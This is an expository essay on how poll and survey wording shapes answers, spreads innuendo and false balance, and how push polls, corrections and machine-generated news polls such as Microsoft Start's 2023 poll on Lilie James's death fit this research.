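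Suppose a poll beside the tax article asks how many potholes readers drive over in a week. If the options are "none", "one", "two" and "three or more", a driver who hits three will conclude that the roads are unusually bad. If the lowest option is "fewer than five", the same driver may feel lucky. Readers would draw these conclusions about the town's roads even if a model had picked the ranges without any data on potholes.

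### Opinions about a law that did not exist

In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues told residents of the Cincinnati area that some people thought the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed, and asked whether they agreed. No such act existed, but about a third of respondents agreed or disagreed. When interviewers began by asking whether people had an opinion on it, only a tenth or less gave one.

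These answers may have expressed real attitudes to government. A person who distrusts the government might guess that an act with such a name gives officials more power, and support its repeal without ever having heard of it. But it would be wrong to report that answer as public opinion about the act, and the experiment gives no reason to think that people still held a view on the subject the next day.

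If the software behind an automatic poll misreads an article and asks about a council scheme that does not exist, some readers will probably vote on it anyway. If the only options are "Support" and "Oppose", the published shares will add up to 100 per cent however few people had heard of the scheme. The Cincinnati interviewers recorded the two-thirds who gave no opinion, but a website that reports only votes leaves out everyone who read the question and did not vote.

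### Whether a gap in answers is a change of mind

Random assignment means that the questions caused these gaps in answers. It does not follow that they changed anyone's opinion.

Someone may want the government to do more for poor people but think that existing welfare programmes are badly run. This person would say "too little" if asked about assistance to the poor and "too much" if asked about welfare. Both answers are sincere, and they are consistent with each other because the questions are about different things. If half of a sample of such people were asked each question, the results would show a huge gap even though nobody had changed their mind.

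Trends over time support this account. Smith and Son calculate a net score by subtracting the share who said "too much" from the share who said "too little". Between 1990 and 1994, when politicians of both parties were promising to reform welfare, the net score for welfare fell by 35 points, from −14.0 to −49.3. The score for assistance to the poor fell by only 18 points, from +62.0 to +43.8. If the two wordings were a harsh and a kind way of measuring the same opinion, the scores should have moved more closely together. They did so between 2014 and 2018, when both rose by about 15 points. Opinion evidently shifted in those years, and either wording, used consistently, could detect the shift, even though the two scores remained more than 80 points apart.

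Rasinski (1988), in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, compared this view with the older idea that wording persuades people. Rasinski reasoned that persuasion should mostly affect people without firm views. Earlier researchers had looked for such people among the less educated and the politically moderate. The results did not fit this prediction well. In 1984, replacing "assistance to big cities" with "solving the problems of the big cities" raised the share who said "too little" was being spent from 18 to 51 per cent among people who had been to college, but only from 30 to 49 per cent among those who had not finished high school.

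The results were not all consistent, as less educated people reacted more strongly on a few items, such as mass transport. Wording also made a difference where the meaning hardly seemed to change. When asked about "assistance to the poor", 64 per cent said that the country spent too little, compared with 70 per cent for "caring for the poor". Rasinski accepted that the warmer verb might have persuaded some people, but thought that most of the evidence supported a change of meaning as the explanation. Education is only a rough guide to how firmly someone holds a view on city budgets, and the survey did not ask people what had come to mind as they answered.

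The different-questions account explains gaps between wordings that mean different things, but it cannot explain much of the gap between two groups that heard identical words. In the abortion and reporters experiments, only the preceding question differed. The account also cannot explain why some people would have blamed crime mainly on individuals or mainly on society depending on which statement they heard, since no coherent opinion fits both answers.

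It also assumes that people had an opinion before anyone asked, and many may not have. If Zaller and Feldman are right that people put answers together from whatever comes to mind, the question helps form the opinion, so it makes little sense to ask which wording measured their true opinion. The Public Affairs Act is the extreme case, because nobody could have held a view about it before the interview.

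Including arguments in a question can help people express an opinion, but it may not give them a lasting one. In the 1989 pilot study of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, some respondents got questions that included the rival arguments politicians use, and others got versions without them. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, found that changing the framing altered support on two of the four issues tested, but there was only modest evidence that including the arguments made people's answers more stable. Kinder and Nelson, who analysed the same pilot study, found that the arguments made it easier for people to express an opinion. The resulting answers were generally no more extreme or stable, and had no greater bearing on how people judged leading politicians.

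Which account fits better depends on the subject and on how the versions differ. Most American adults have heard of welfare and have feelings about it, and "welfare" and "the poor" are different things, so the 45-point gap is best understood as answers to two questions. When the subject is an obscure bill, and a large share of people choose "don't know" when given the option or a neighbouring question changes the result, many of the recorded opinions were probably formed on the spot.

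The invented tax poll involves both. A resident who has supported the tax for months may still click "No, cut the waste first" because no other option fits better, and so answer a different question. Another resident, who learned of the tax a minute ago from the article, may have no view beyond the one the poll suggests. There is a real chance that the poll has affected what someone thinks only in the second case, and even then the split-ballot evidence cannot show that the effect lasts after the resident answers.

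### How published results can mislead without persuading anyone

Smith gave the example of a politician who sees only the welfare figure and decides to cut public assistance, expecting no political backlash. An administrator who sees only the figure for the poor might conclude that existing programmes are popular. Both would have read the numbers correctly but mistaken the answers to one question for the public's view of a whole subject.

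Polls on websites add a distortion that interview surveys mostly avoid. An interviewer puts the question to everyone in the sample, and most people answer it. Website readers see the wording first and then decide whether to vote, so the wording can change who answers as well as how they answer. The effect is easier to see in numbers of votes than in percentages. These are the votes from the first day of the earlier example, when the site showed each tax poll 5,000 times:

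| | Neutral poll | Loaded poll |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the tax | 104 | 93 |
| All other votes | 96 | 207 |

The loaded poll drew only 11 fewer votes for the tax than the neutral poll, but 111 more other votes. Most of the gap between 52 and 31 per cent support could therefore come from angry residents who would have scrolled past the neutral poll. Even with all 104 of the neutral poll's supporters, the loaded poll would have shown only 33 per cent in favour. The site assigned the polls at random, but comparing the percentages is not a proper split-ballot experiment because the people who chose to vote no longer form two randomly assigned groups. A fairer comparison would use everyone who saw each poll, whether or not they voted. On that basis, 2.1 per cent of readers voted for the tax under the neutral wording and 1.9 per cent under the loaded one.

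Combining answers to different wordings in one total creates a further problem. YouGov's *Government Welfare* (2024) randomly assigned 1,110 American adults to questions about either "welfare" or "assistance" for various groups. Its overall totals cover both versions, so the 60 per cent who said that homeless people get "not enough" were not all answering the same question. This does little harm when wordings are assigned at random, because the mix stays close to half and half and a later survey with the same mix would be comparable. But if an automatic poll shows its most-clicked wording more and more often, the mix changes, and the total can fall even if opinions stay the same. A councillor who saw support for a tax fall each day in such a poll might wrongly think that the town was turning against it.

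## How questions suggest claims, from innuendo to push polls

The loaded tax poll puts an accusation of mismanagement in front of everyone who scrolls down the page, including people who never vote in it. Split-ballot experiments record answers, so they can't show what those non-voters come to believe. The wording alone may lead them to believe something about the council that nobody has stated. Psychologists have studied this kind of suggestion since at least the 1970s, often using invented people. Humans wrote the questions in all the experiments below, so applying the results to machine-generated polls is again an inference.

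### Claims that survive either answer

Linguists identify a sentence's presuppositions by negating it, or turning it into a question, and checking which claims it still takes for granted. "The council's mismanagement ruined the roads" claims that the council mismanaged something and that this ruined the roads. "The council's mismanagement did not ruin the roads" denies the second claim but still assumes the first. The question "Did the council's mismanagement ruin the roads?" also assumes the first, so a reader who clicks "No" does not dispute that the council mismanaged something.

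Most presuppositions are harmless. An article from the University of Colorado Boulder (2021) gives the example of someone asking for another cookie, which presupposes that they have already had one. The article is more critical of headlines, where question words such as "why" often introduce presuppositions that manipulate the reader. "Why is the council short of money?" presents the shortage to a newcomer to local politics as a given and leaves only its cause open.

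In conversation, a listener can interrupt to reject a question's presupposition, although this is awkward. Readers of a two-button poll can object only by not voting.

The choice of verb matters too. "If you knew that the councillor had taken a bribe, would you vote for her?" hints that the bribe is real and the voter hasn't found out, because people can only know things that are true. "If you heard that the councillor had taken a bribe" is weaker, since people often hear things that are false. A model that changed "heard" to "knew" while tidying a draft would strengthen the accusation, and an editor could easily miss the change.

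### Innuendo and the reason for asking

Innuendo in the form of a question suggests a damaging claim without asserting it, and lets the writer answer complaints by saying it was only a question. "Did the councillor take a bribe?" does not presuppose any bribery, and "No" denies it completely, so any damage comes from the question being asked.

In the classic research, *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues studied incriminating questions and denials in the media. *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982) reports that people tended to infer guilt both from questions, such as "Did Maxwell strike his teacher?", and from denials, such as "Maxwell did not strike his teacher". A newspaper that denies a rumour may therefore spread suspicion to readers who had never heard it.

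*Innuendo alone can fuel conspiracy theories, research shows* (2018) reports a University of Exeter study in which news coverage that only implied coincidences and connections led people to false beliefs. Journalists can create such innuendo unwittingly, for instance by quoting people who question a company's motives. Software that drafts a poll from such an article could turn the quotation into a question and drop the speaker's name.

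Swann and colleagues explain the effect with a theory of conversation by the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice argued that people cooperate when they talk and follow rules, one of which is to say only things for which they have evidence. Listeners therefore assume that someone who asks a pointed question has grounds for it. The strength of that inference depends on when such a question would get asked:

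odds after the question = odds before it × (chance of the question if the claim is true ÷ chance of the question if it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks that 2 per cent of councillors take bribes, or odds of 2 to 98. If a newspaper is ten times as likely to ask whether a councillor took a bribe when there was one than when there wasn't, its question raises the odds to 20 to 98, a probability of about 17 per cent. If the newspaper asks this about every councillor, the question is equally likely whether or not there was a bribe, so the reader should learn nothing from it. These figures are invented, but experiments by Swann and colleagues tested something close to this difference.

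In the first experiment, 155 male students judged how outgoing a woman was from a recorded interview. The interviewer had asked her either six questions that probed for extroversion, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?", or six that probed for introversion, such as "In what situations do you wish you could be more outgoing?" Some students heard only the questions, some only the answers and some both, while a comparison group heard neither. On a scale from 1 to 7 (most extroverted), the comparison group gave an average rating of 4.40. Students who heard only the questions gave an average of 4.98 after the extrovert set and 3.77 after the introvert set. The gap was somewhat wider among those who heard the answers, but chance could explain the difference.

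The students who heard only the questions recognised that the questions were biased but were still influenced by them. The more biased they thought the questions were, the more extreme their conclusions about the woman (a correlation of 0.41). They may have reasoned that nobody would ask such one-sided questions without knowing something about her. A reader who notices that the tax poll is loaded could likewise take the hostile questions as a sign that the council has done something to deserve them.

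In the second experiment, with 198 male students, half learned that the interviewer had never met the woman and had drawn the set of questions at random from a fishbowl, so the interviewer had no reason for asking them. The others learned nothing about where the questions came from. The table shows the average ratings.

| What students heard | Told about the fishbowl? | After introvert questions | After extrovert questions |
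|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | No | 3.74 | 5.05 |
| Questions only | Yes | 4.12 | 4.10 |
| Questions and answers | No | 3.95 | 5.17 |
| Questions and answers | Yes | 3.81 | 4.76 |

Once students knew about the fishbowl, the questions alone had no effect. But students who also heard the answers were still swayed, even though chance had decided which answers the woman could give. Most people can recall being lively at some party and shy at another. In 40 interviews from an earlier study that Swann and colleagues reanalysed, people went along with the premise of a leading question 97 per cent of the time, whether or not it fitted them.

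The explanation fits less well with the answers of the 99 students who heard nothing about the fishbowl. Of these, 59 still said the interviewer knew nothing about the woman, but only 29 thought the questions were random. Perhaps the students assumed that the interviewer had chosen the questions for some purpose, without assuming that she had evidence.

An automatic poll can resemble the fishbowl. If software would write a question about mismanagement for almost any article about a council, the question is no evidence of mismanagement, and readers are wrong to assume that a journalist had grounds for it. A label saying that software wrote the poll might therefore weaken the innuendo, but it might do nothing if readers suppose that the software found something in the article or in its training data. Judging by the fishbowl results, even a label that removed the suggestion in the question could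 leave readers just as impressed by the published votes.

### Push polls and message tests

Political campaigns have long used questions to make accusations. In a push poll, the campaign wants to persuade voters and has little or no interest in their answers. In a statement issued in 2007 and updated in 2015, the American Association for Public Opinion Research condemns push polls as unethical telemarketing that exploits people's trust in research, but it also warns against calling every poll with negative questions a push poll. Campaigns routinely run message tests, which are genuine surveys that measure how voters react to possible arguments, including attacks. The table lists the usual signs of each.

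| | Push poll | Message test |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One question or a few, about one candidate or issue | More than a few questions, usually about several candidates or both sides |
| People reached | Often many thousands, with no random sample | A random sample, typically 400 to 1,500 |
| Who is calling | No name or a false one | The call centre gives its name, but often not its client's |
| Questions about the voter | Not needed | Age, education and party, usually near the end |
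| Use of the answers | Little or none | Analysts use them to choose campaign messages |

The number of people reached most clearly separates push polls from message tests because it follows from their purpose. Suppose a candidate loses five votes for every hundred people who hear an accusation. The candidate would lose 40 votes from a message test with 800 voters, far too few to justify running it to win votes, and 3,000 from a push poll of 60,000. A campaign that only wants information gains little from interviewing tens of thousands of people.

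Whether a call names its sponsor is a poor guide to whether it is a push poll, since legitimate firms often withhold the name to avoid biasing the answers. AAPOR accepts that message tests may need a tone as harsh as campaign advertising, but holds them to the same standards of truth and fairness as any other poll. Even a message test conducted as real research can spread a falsehood to 800 people.

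Campaigns use message tests because people's answers change. *Forecasting Issue Elections through Message Testing* describes the usual sequence, in which interviewers ask how people would vote, present arguments in questions that often begin "what if you knew", and then ask about the vote again. A significant number of voters often change their answer during the survey. In January 1990, for example, the tobacco industry asked Montana voters to suppose they knew that a proposed cigarette tax would increase sales at stores on Indian reservations. By comparing answers to the two vote questions, a campaign can learn which argument changes them, but it cannot learn how long the change lasts without a later interview.

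Public pollsters use the same form. In an example from Graham and Coppock (2021), Quinnipiac asked Americans in November 2017 whether they would be more or less likely to support the Republican tax plan if they knew it would significantly increase the national debt. Quinnipiac wanted to measure opinion, but everyone who heard the question also learned that the plan might add to the debt, and the words "if you knew" made the increase sound certain.

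Automatic polls beside articles show several of AAPOR's warning signs for push polls. They have one question, reach thousands of readers, use no random sample and may not identify who wrote the question. They aren't push polls, because publishers run them to get clicks rather than to win votes for or against the council. But an accusation in the question may reach as many people as it would in a push poll.

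The most notorious alleged push poll concerned John McCain, George W. Bush's rival for the 2000 Republican presidential nomination. *Hypothetically Speaking, Beware* (2011), an article from Stanford University's business school, says the poll asked South Carolina voters whether they would vote for McCain if they learned that he had fathered an illegitimate child. The article presents the story as fact but cites no recording, script or witness, and does not say who made the calls or paid for them. Bush's campaign denied responsibility for calls of this kind. McCain lost the South Carolina primary, but his defeat doesn't show whether the question changed any votes. Measuring its effect would require counting the voters who heard it and comparing them with similar voters who did not.

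### Hypothetical questions in experiments

Experiments can supply the comparison that the South Carolina story lacks. In several experiments, Fitzsimons and Shiv (2001), in *Nonconscious and Contaminative Effects of Hypothetical Questions on Subsequent Decision Making*, found that asking people about purely hypothetical information biased their later choices. According to Stanford GSB's summary, push-poll questions in the voting experiment reduced the share of participants who voted for the targeted candidate. Thinking harder about the question made the effect stronger, mainly when the hypothetical information was relevant to the decision. In interviews afterwards, participants seemed unaware that the question had influenced them.

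Careful thought made people more susceptible because a person who considers "Would you vote for her if she had taken a bribe?" has to imagine the bribe and its consequences. The more vividly they do so, the more thoughts of a corrupt candidate they have to draw on when they vote, and the exercise gives them no reason to doubt those thoughts.

Moore, Neal, Fitzsimons and Shiv (2012) tested this explanation in six studies in *Wolves in sheep's clothing*. The first found that a hypothetical question makes the good or bad knowledge it mentions more accessible, meaning that it comes to mind more easily. This is close to what Zaller and Feldman call a salient consideration. The other five varied conditions that should make knowledge more or less accessible, and measured voting choices, legal decisions and consumption. The questions had a larger effect when they matched what people already believed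 and when people thought about them at length. They had a smaller effect after a delay and when people were aware of the possible influence.

If people already suspect that politicians are corrupt, a question about a bribe brings that suspicion to mind. A question that conflicts with their beliefs should influence them less. Residents who think the council wastes money should therefore react more strongly to the loaded tax poll than residents who trust the council. Such questions would tend to strengthen existing opinions more often than change them, although a small effect could still decide the vote of a person with mixed feelings.

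Medical News Today reports two widely repeated figures from this research. In one group, 37 per cent said they would be less likely to vote for a politician who had accepted a bribe, and in another, 83 per cent said they would be more likely to vote for one who had refused a bribe. The groups answered opposite questions, so the 46-point gap does not measure either question's influence. To measure that, researchers have to compare how the two groups vote afterwards, as the experiments on voting choices did.

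The studies of jurors come closer to a real setting. Medical News Today describes one in which people waiting for jury service took part in a simulated jury selection. Those who answered questions alluding to the defendant's gang membership were more likely to find the defendant guilty, and recommended harsher sentences, than those whose questions didn't mention a gang. Lawyers in American trials use such questions to find biased jurors, so the procedure may create some of the bias it is meant to detect.

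Accounts differ on whether a warning helps. In *Hypothetically tweaking* (2011), a news release from the University of Alberta, jurors who learned that lawyers had written the question and that it should not affect their judgement were less likely to convict than jurors without the warning. Stanford GSB reports that the gang question led to more guilty verdicts even though the questionnaire included an instruction not to draw conclusions from the question. Both could be true if the warning reduced the effect without removing it.

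On balance, the evidence suggests that awareness of a question's influence gives people some protection. Moore and colleagues list awareness among the factors that weaken the effect, and Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004) found that people corrected for the influence of questions about their intentions once they saw the questions as persuasion. A general reminder that a question is "only hypothetical" probably helps less than saying who wrote the question and why. Readers of an automatic poll would usually get neither the reminder nor that information.

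### False memories of matching news

Hypothetical questions may have a lasting influence by creating false memories, whereas the effect of merely bringing an idea to mind should fade within days. *Push polls increase false memories for fake news stories* (2021), by Murphy, Lynch, Loftus and Egan, reports four studies with 1,290 participants. The researchers asked push-poll questions, such as whether people would be more or less likely to vote for someone under investigation for tax fraud, and later presented fabricated news stories. People were significantly more likely to report remembering a fabricated story if they had answered a push-poll question on the same matter.

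The effect held for positive and negative stories, and for both well-known and fictitious public figures. It was stronger when a week passed between the push poll and the news story. Moore and colleagues found that delay weakens the influence of hypothetical questions, but the two groups measured different things. An idea a question brings to mind becomes less prominent with time, whereas people tend to forget where they came across information before they forget the information itself. A week later, the story about tax fraud may feel familiar, and a person who has forgotten the poll may conclude that they saw it on the news.

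People report false memories even without push polls, so a push poll's effect should be measured as the increase over that baseline. The week before Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum, Murphy, Loftus and colleagues showed 3,140 people four real news stories about the campaign and two made-up ones (*False Memories for Fake News During Ireland's Abortion Referendum*, 2019). Almost half said they remembered at least one of the made-up events. Some may have been guessing or trying to seem informed. The push-poll studies account for this by assigning people to groups at random, which should make such answers about equally common in each group.

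Someone can falsely remember a report of tax fraud and still doubt it, or believe it and vote for the politician anyway. But the finding shows how a question that asserts nothing could support a later falsehood. If an automated poll asked residents how they would feel if a councillor's relative won the road contract, and a made-up post a week later said this had happened, some residents might falsely recall reading about it in the local paper. No experiment described here tested that sequence with machine-written questions.

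### What a correction achieves

Nyhan and Reifler, in *Displacing misinformation about events*, tested how far a correction can undo innuendo. In October 2012 they had the polling company YouGov show about 1,000 Americans short news dispatches about Don Swensen, a fictional Alaska state senator who had suddenly resigned. The comparison group read three dispatches that gave no reason for the resignation. The innuendo group also read that rumours linked it to the indictment of a major donor, and that unconfirmed reports tied Swensen to a bribery scandal. Another dispatch mentioned a member of his staff shredding documents. The innuendo was presented as reported rumours rather than questions, so the experiment bears on polls only indirectly.

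Two more groups read the innuendo followed by a correction. One correction was a denial from Swensen, backed by a letter from prosecutors saying he was not under investigation. The other added a different explanation to this denial, that Swensen had accepted a job as a university president and could not announce it earlier. Everyone then did word puzzles to clear the dispatches from immediate memory, and afterward gave their opinions. The table shows the average ratings.

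| What people read | Opinion of Swensen (1 to 6, higher is better) | Likelihood that he took bribes or broke the law (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation with no reason | 2.75 | 2.86 |
| Innuendo | 2.17 | 3.65 |
| Innuendo and denial | 2.36 | 3.41 |
| Innuendo, denial and new explanation | 2.83 | 2.93 |

The innuendo lowered opinions of Swensen by 0.58 points and raised belief in his guilt by almost 0.8 points. Judging from the reported margins of error, these effects are roughly 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations. The denial undid only about a third of the damage, even with the prosecutors' letter. Adding the new explanation undid nearly all of it.

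Nyhan and Reifler argue that people want a cause for an event and will keep a discredited one until they have a replacement. Denying that bribery caused the resignation leaves it unexplained, while the university job provides another explanation. The job may also have made Swensen look better, which would help explain why his popularity recovered, though probably not why suspicion that he had broken the law fell.

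Even people who read the fuller correction still thought, on average, that it was somewhat likely Swensen had resigned because of a bribery investigation. When Nyhan and Reifler weighted the results to match the American population, the advantage of the new explanation over the denial shrank, and for opinions of Swensen it was no longer statistically significant.

A correction can be more effective when it comes from someone in a position to know that the claim is false. *Debriefing works* followed up participants in a study that had shown them fabricated news stories and then told them which ones were made up. The rate of false memories fell from 12 per cent in the original study to 7.25 per cent at the follow-up. It also fell for invented stories that the participants had not seen before, so the debriefing may have made them warier in general. Because the figures compare the same people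 at two times, part of the fall could be due to the passage of time or practice with such studies.

These findings suggest that replacing "mismanagement" in the loaded tax poll with neutral wording would protect later readers but not those who had already seen the accusation. If the news site added a note saying there was no evidence of mismanagement, those readers would still wonder why the roads were so bad. On Nyhan and Reifler's account, the note should also give the actual cause, such as a harsh winter or a cut in central government funding, if the site can establish it. If the accusation had no particular basis, the site would at least need to say how the question arose.

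### From experiments to real voters

A similar rumour would probably affect a familiar politician's reputation less than it affected Swensen's, because participants knew about Swensen only from the dispatches. If, as Zaller and Feldman propose, people average the considerations that come to mind, a new accusation makes up half of the total for someone with one other consideration in mind and a tenth for someone with nine others. The false-memory studies included well-known figures, but memory of a news story may be easier to change than a vote.

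Local politics may resemble the Swensen experiment more than national politics does. Many residents could not name their councillors, and a poll might be the only thing they read about a councillor all year. Strong effects are therefore more plausible for the road tax than for a presidential election, but this is an inference.

The experiments also covered much shorter periods than a campaign. Swann and colleagues' students gave their ratings straight after the recording, and Nyhan and Reifler's participants gave theirs after a few puzzles. The longest gap between a question and a fabricated story in the push-poll research was a week. Campaigns last for months, during which people hear rival claims and forget things. The experiments also measured ratings, mock verdicts, choices in a study and reported memories, not votes in an election. A field experiment could randomly assign real voters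 to receive an accusing question and then measure their opinions weeks later, but this would raise an ethical problem because the researchers would be running a push poll.

### What automation changes

AAPOR applies the same rule to automated calls as to any others, that advocacy should not pose as research. Similarly, a question that mentions "the council's mismanagement" presupposes mismanagement whether a campaign worker or a language model wrote it, and there is no evidence that innuendo is more persuasive because a machine wrote it. Machine generation mainly changes how many people a question can reach, how closely it can be tailored to each of them, and how easily anyone can trace it.

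Push polls used to be short because campaigns paid callers by the hour and had every reason to end the call once the accusation was made. An AI interviewer can ask about both candidates, collect the voter's age and education, and thank the voter politely for little extra money. Such a push poll would lack most of the signs that AAPOR tells voters to look for. The number of people contacted would no longer identify a push poll either, since Anthropic's interviews with more than 80,000 people show that a genuine study can now be far larger than a traditional push poll. The remaining test would be whether anyone used the answers, which an outsider can seldom check.

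Tailoring could make each question more effective. Moore and colleagues found stronger effects when a hypothetical question matched what people already believed. Software with a record of someone's reading or earlier answers could show a question about waste to a resident who dislikes taxes and one about neglected roads to a resident who drives to work. Taboola already bases suggested prompts on readers' browsing histories, though to increase engagement rather than to persuade. No study described here measured whether tailored push-poll questions work better than a single well-chosen one, and a model's predictions about a reader's beliefs may often be wrong.

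Machine-generated polls would also be harder to complain about. AAPOR advises people who suspect a push poll to ask for the interviewing organisation's name and location and to take notes on the questions, but a poll beside an article has no caller to ask. Some American states have laws on push polls, but a complaint still needs a record of the wording. If software writes a different question for each reader, the company that runs it may be the only one with that record. A councillor might learn from a resident that "some poll" had mentioned bribery and have no way to find out what it asked or how many people saw it. The councillor would then find it hard to follow Nyhan and Reifler's advice, because they cannot offer a better explanation without knowing what the question had seemed to explain.

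## How a poll can make a factual matter look like an open question

One complaint about a machine-generated poll did get results. On the night of 25 October 2023, police found Lilie James, a 21-year-old water polo coach, dead at the Sydney school where she worked. Microsoft republished The Guardian's article about her death under licence on its news service, Microsoft Start, and Microsoft's software placed a poll beside it. According to ACS's *Microsoft AI inserts distressing poll in article*, the poll asked "What do you think is the reason behind the woman's death?" and offered murder, accident or suicide as answers.

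### The Microsoft Start incident

Readers objected quickly. The Verge's *Microsoft AI inserted a distasteful poll into a news report*, published on 31 October 2023, mentions angry comments that were already five days old, so the poll had probably gone up within a day or so of the death. Some commenters thought the Guardian's journalists were responsible, and a few wanted the writer fired, even though the poll was labelled "Insights from AI".

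Microsoft removed the poll, but the critical comments stayed up for a time, according to Ars Technica's *Inserted AI-generated Microsoft poll about woman’s death rankles The Guardian* (2023). On 31 October Anna Bateson, chief executive of the Guardian Media Group, wrote to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The Guardian had previously asked Microsoft not to apply experimental generative AI to its journalism. Bateson asked the company to take full responsibility in a note added to the poll, and complained that readers were not told that Microsoft owned and ran the technology.

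Microsoft said it had "deactivated Microsoft-generated polls for all news articles" and was investigating the cause, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches probe after AI poll on woman's death sparks blowback* (2023). It added that a poll "should not have appeared alongside an article of this nature". Microsoft described the mistake as one of placement and did not comment on the poll's wording.

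The wording was also a problem, because how someone died is a question of fact, and Microsoft Start readers had only one news article to base an answer on. Police had reviewed the school's security footage by 2.45 the next morning, and a pathologist carried out a post-mortem on 30 and 31 October. Two years later, the State Coroner of New South Wales drew on fourteen volumes of evidence and formally found that James died as a result of homicide (O'Sullivan, 2025, *Inquest into the deaths of Lilie James and Paul Thijssen*). A coroner in that state can name the person who caused a death but cannot classify it as murder, so O'Sullivan could not formally have chosen the poll's first answer.

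The incident is good evidence that a machine-generated poll can cause offence and damage a journalist's reputation. No one measured whether it changed what readers believed about the death, and a reader who was furious about the poll may have had no doubt about how James died. Some commenters wrongly believed that the Guardian's journalists were behind the poll, but commenters are a self-selected group, so their comments are not evidence of how common that belief was.

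### How a poll signals that a matter is open

A matter can be open because nobody knows the answer, because experts disagree, or because the answer depends on what people value. Residents who agree on every fact about the roads can still disagree about whether to pay for them, so the road tax is a proper subject for an opinion poll. How James died was still an open question on 26 October, but only because investigators had not finished their work. The poll was misleading because it implied that readers' opinions had some bearing on the answer.

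A poll can make a question seem more open to someone without changing what they believe. Someone who is sure that vaccines do not cause autism might see a poll about it and conclude that reasonable people disagree. They would still give the same answer, but might be more willing to let a school treat vaccination as a matter of personal belief. But if someone wrongly thinks that a disputed matter is settled, a poll that makes it look open brings their view closer to the truth.

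The simplest way to make a factual matter look open is to ask about it, because the audience assumes, as with innuendo, that someone had a reason for asking. In 2018 BBC Radio Cambridgeshire planned a debate on the question "Is climate change real?" Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, refused to take part, and the station found a replacement. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, a philosophy paper, argues that opening a real debate with this yes-or-no question presupposes that the truth is not fully settled. The station could have asked which measures governments should take first and still had plenty to debate.

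A poll also makes a question look open by listing several answers as possible. Suppose engineers inspect the town's high street and find that frost broke up the surface. A poll beside an article about the damage asks "What do you think damaged the high street?" and offers "Frost", "Heavy lorries" and "Poor workmanship". Residents who had never suspected the council's workers of doing a poor job now have a reason to consider it.

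The psychologist Derek Koehler describes research suggesting that when people divide a question into possible answers, they spread their belief too evenly across those answers. A simple model of this is:

belief after = (1 − w) × belief before + w ÷ number of options

Here w is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. Suppose a resident is 90 per cent sure that frost did the damage and gives the other two causes 5 per cent each. If w is 0.2, belief in frost falls to about 79 per cent and belief in poor workmanship rises to about 11 per cent. If the software splits "Poor workmanship" into "Careless workers" and "Cheap materials", and the resident initially gives each 2.5 per cent, their combined share rises to 14 per cent instead of 11, although the resident has learned nothing about the road. The value of w is invented, and applying this research to polls is an inference.

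Finally, a poll gives positions equal space even when the evidence for them is unequal. "Frost" and "Poor workmanship" appear on buttons of the same size, whatever the engineers found. In news coverage, journalists and researchers call it false balance when a report presents two positions as comparably supported although the evidence strongly favours one. An article can add a sentence about which position most experts hold, but a poll usually shows only the answer buttons.

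### When a missing option makes a matter look settled

Leaving out an answer can also make an open question look settled. Suppose the council has not decided whether to raise property tax, and a poll question reads "Should the council raise property tax by 2 per cent or 3 per cent?" A newcomer would reasonably conclude that some rise is certain. Similarly, a poll that offers only higher tax or higher parking charges as ways to pay for road repairs omits borrowing, cutting other spending and leaving the roads as they are.

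A poll may also leave out the answer that nobody knows. If the engineers had not yet inspected the high street, a poll offering only "Frost" and "Heavy lorries" would suggest that they had narrowed the cause to two. The Microsoft Start poll had no option such as "Wait for the police", so everyone who voted had to guess. Publishing the results then makes the public look more certain than it is, as in Schuman and Presser's experiment on Russian leaders.

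Every list of answers leaves something out, and some omissions are justified. A poll on how to raise vaccination rates does not need an option for people who think vaccines cause autism. An omission misleads only if the missing answer is a serious possibility, which someone has to judge from the evidence. The effect on how open a question seems is an inference, since Schuman and Presser measured people's answers and did not ask how settled they thought the subject was.

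### Experiments on false balance

Most of the relevant experiments concern how people judge agreement among experts. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016), every participant saw a table showing the exact distribution of expert opinion, which is better information than people usually have. Some also saw two comments, one from an expert on each side, and were told how the comments had been chosen.

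The first three studies used reviews of ten unnamed films, five that critics agreed were good and five that divided them. People who saw the most positive and the most negative review alongside the table were worse at telling the two sets apart. The effect was about 0.3 SD in two of the studies and about 0.6 SD in the third, where people had to rate each excerpt before judging the film. In that study, people who read the opposed reviews also thought critics agreed less in general, by about 1.1 SD. Some of them may have been describing the two reviews they had just read rather than the whole table.

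The fourth study is closer to a public issue. Koehler showed 402 Americans one of four statements about economics, with the share of a panel of leading economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. One measure asked for the chance that two economists picked at random would share an opinion. The table already contained the answer:

chance of sharing an opinion = agree² + uncertain² + disagree²

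| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two economists share an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | about 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | about 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant median wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | about 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | about 35% |

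People who also read one comment for and one against perceived less agreement on the first two statements. The comments made little difference on the last two, where the economists were divided. Readers of the comments were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough on the first two statements to guide government policy. The effect was clear when people rated the level of agreement and when they judged the two random economists, but it was not statistically significant when they predicted how many of 20 more economists would agree. Perhaps these readers could still use the figures in the table but had a weaker impression of consensus.

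This changed people's impression of expert opinion. Koehler was not testing whether it changed their own opinions, and he chose subjects on which few people were likely to have strong views. The result applies to polls only by analogy, because his participants read arguments from people they knew to be experts. A button marked "No" comes with no argument and is probably less persuasive. But polls rarely include a table of expert opinion, so their readers have less information to help them correct a false impression.

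Later work tested more familiar subjects. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo (2021) found that reading a contrarian view lowered perceived expert consensus, regardless of the contrarian's expertise and even when the consensus view appeared beside it. Earlier studies of false balance had less consistent results. Koehler reviews several experiments in which people perceived more disagreement among experts after reading newspaper articles that gave space to a supposed link between vaccines and autism. But in another team's study, opposing news articles raised uncertainty about one scientific controversy and lowered it about another.

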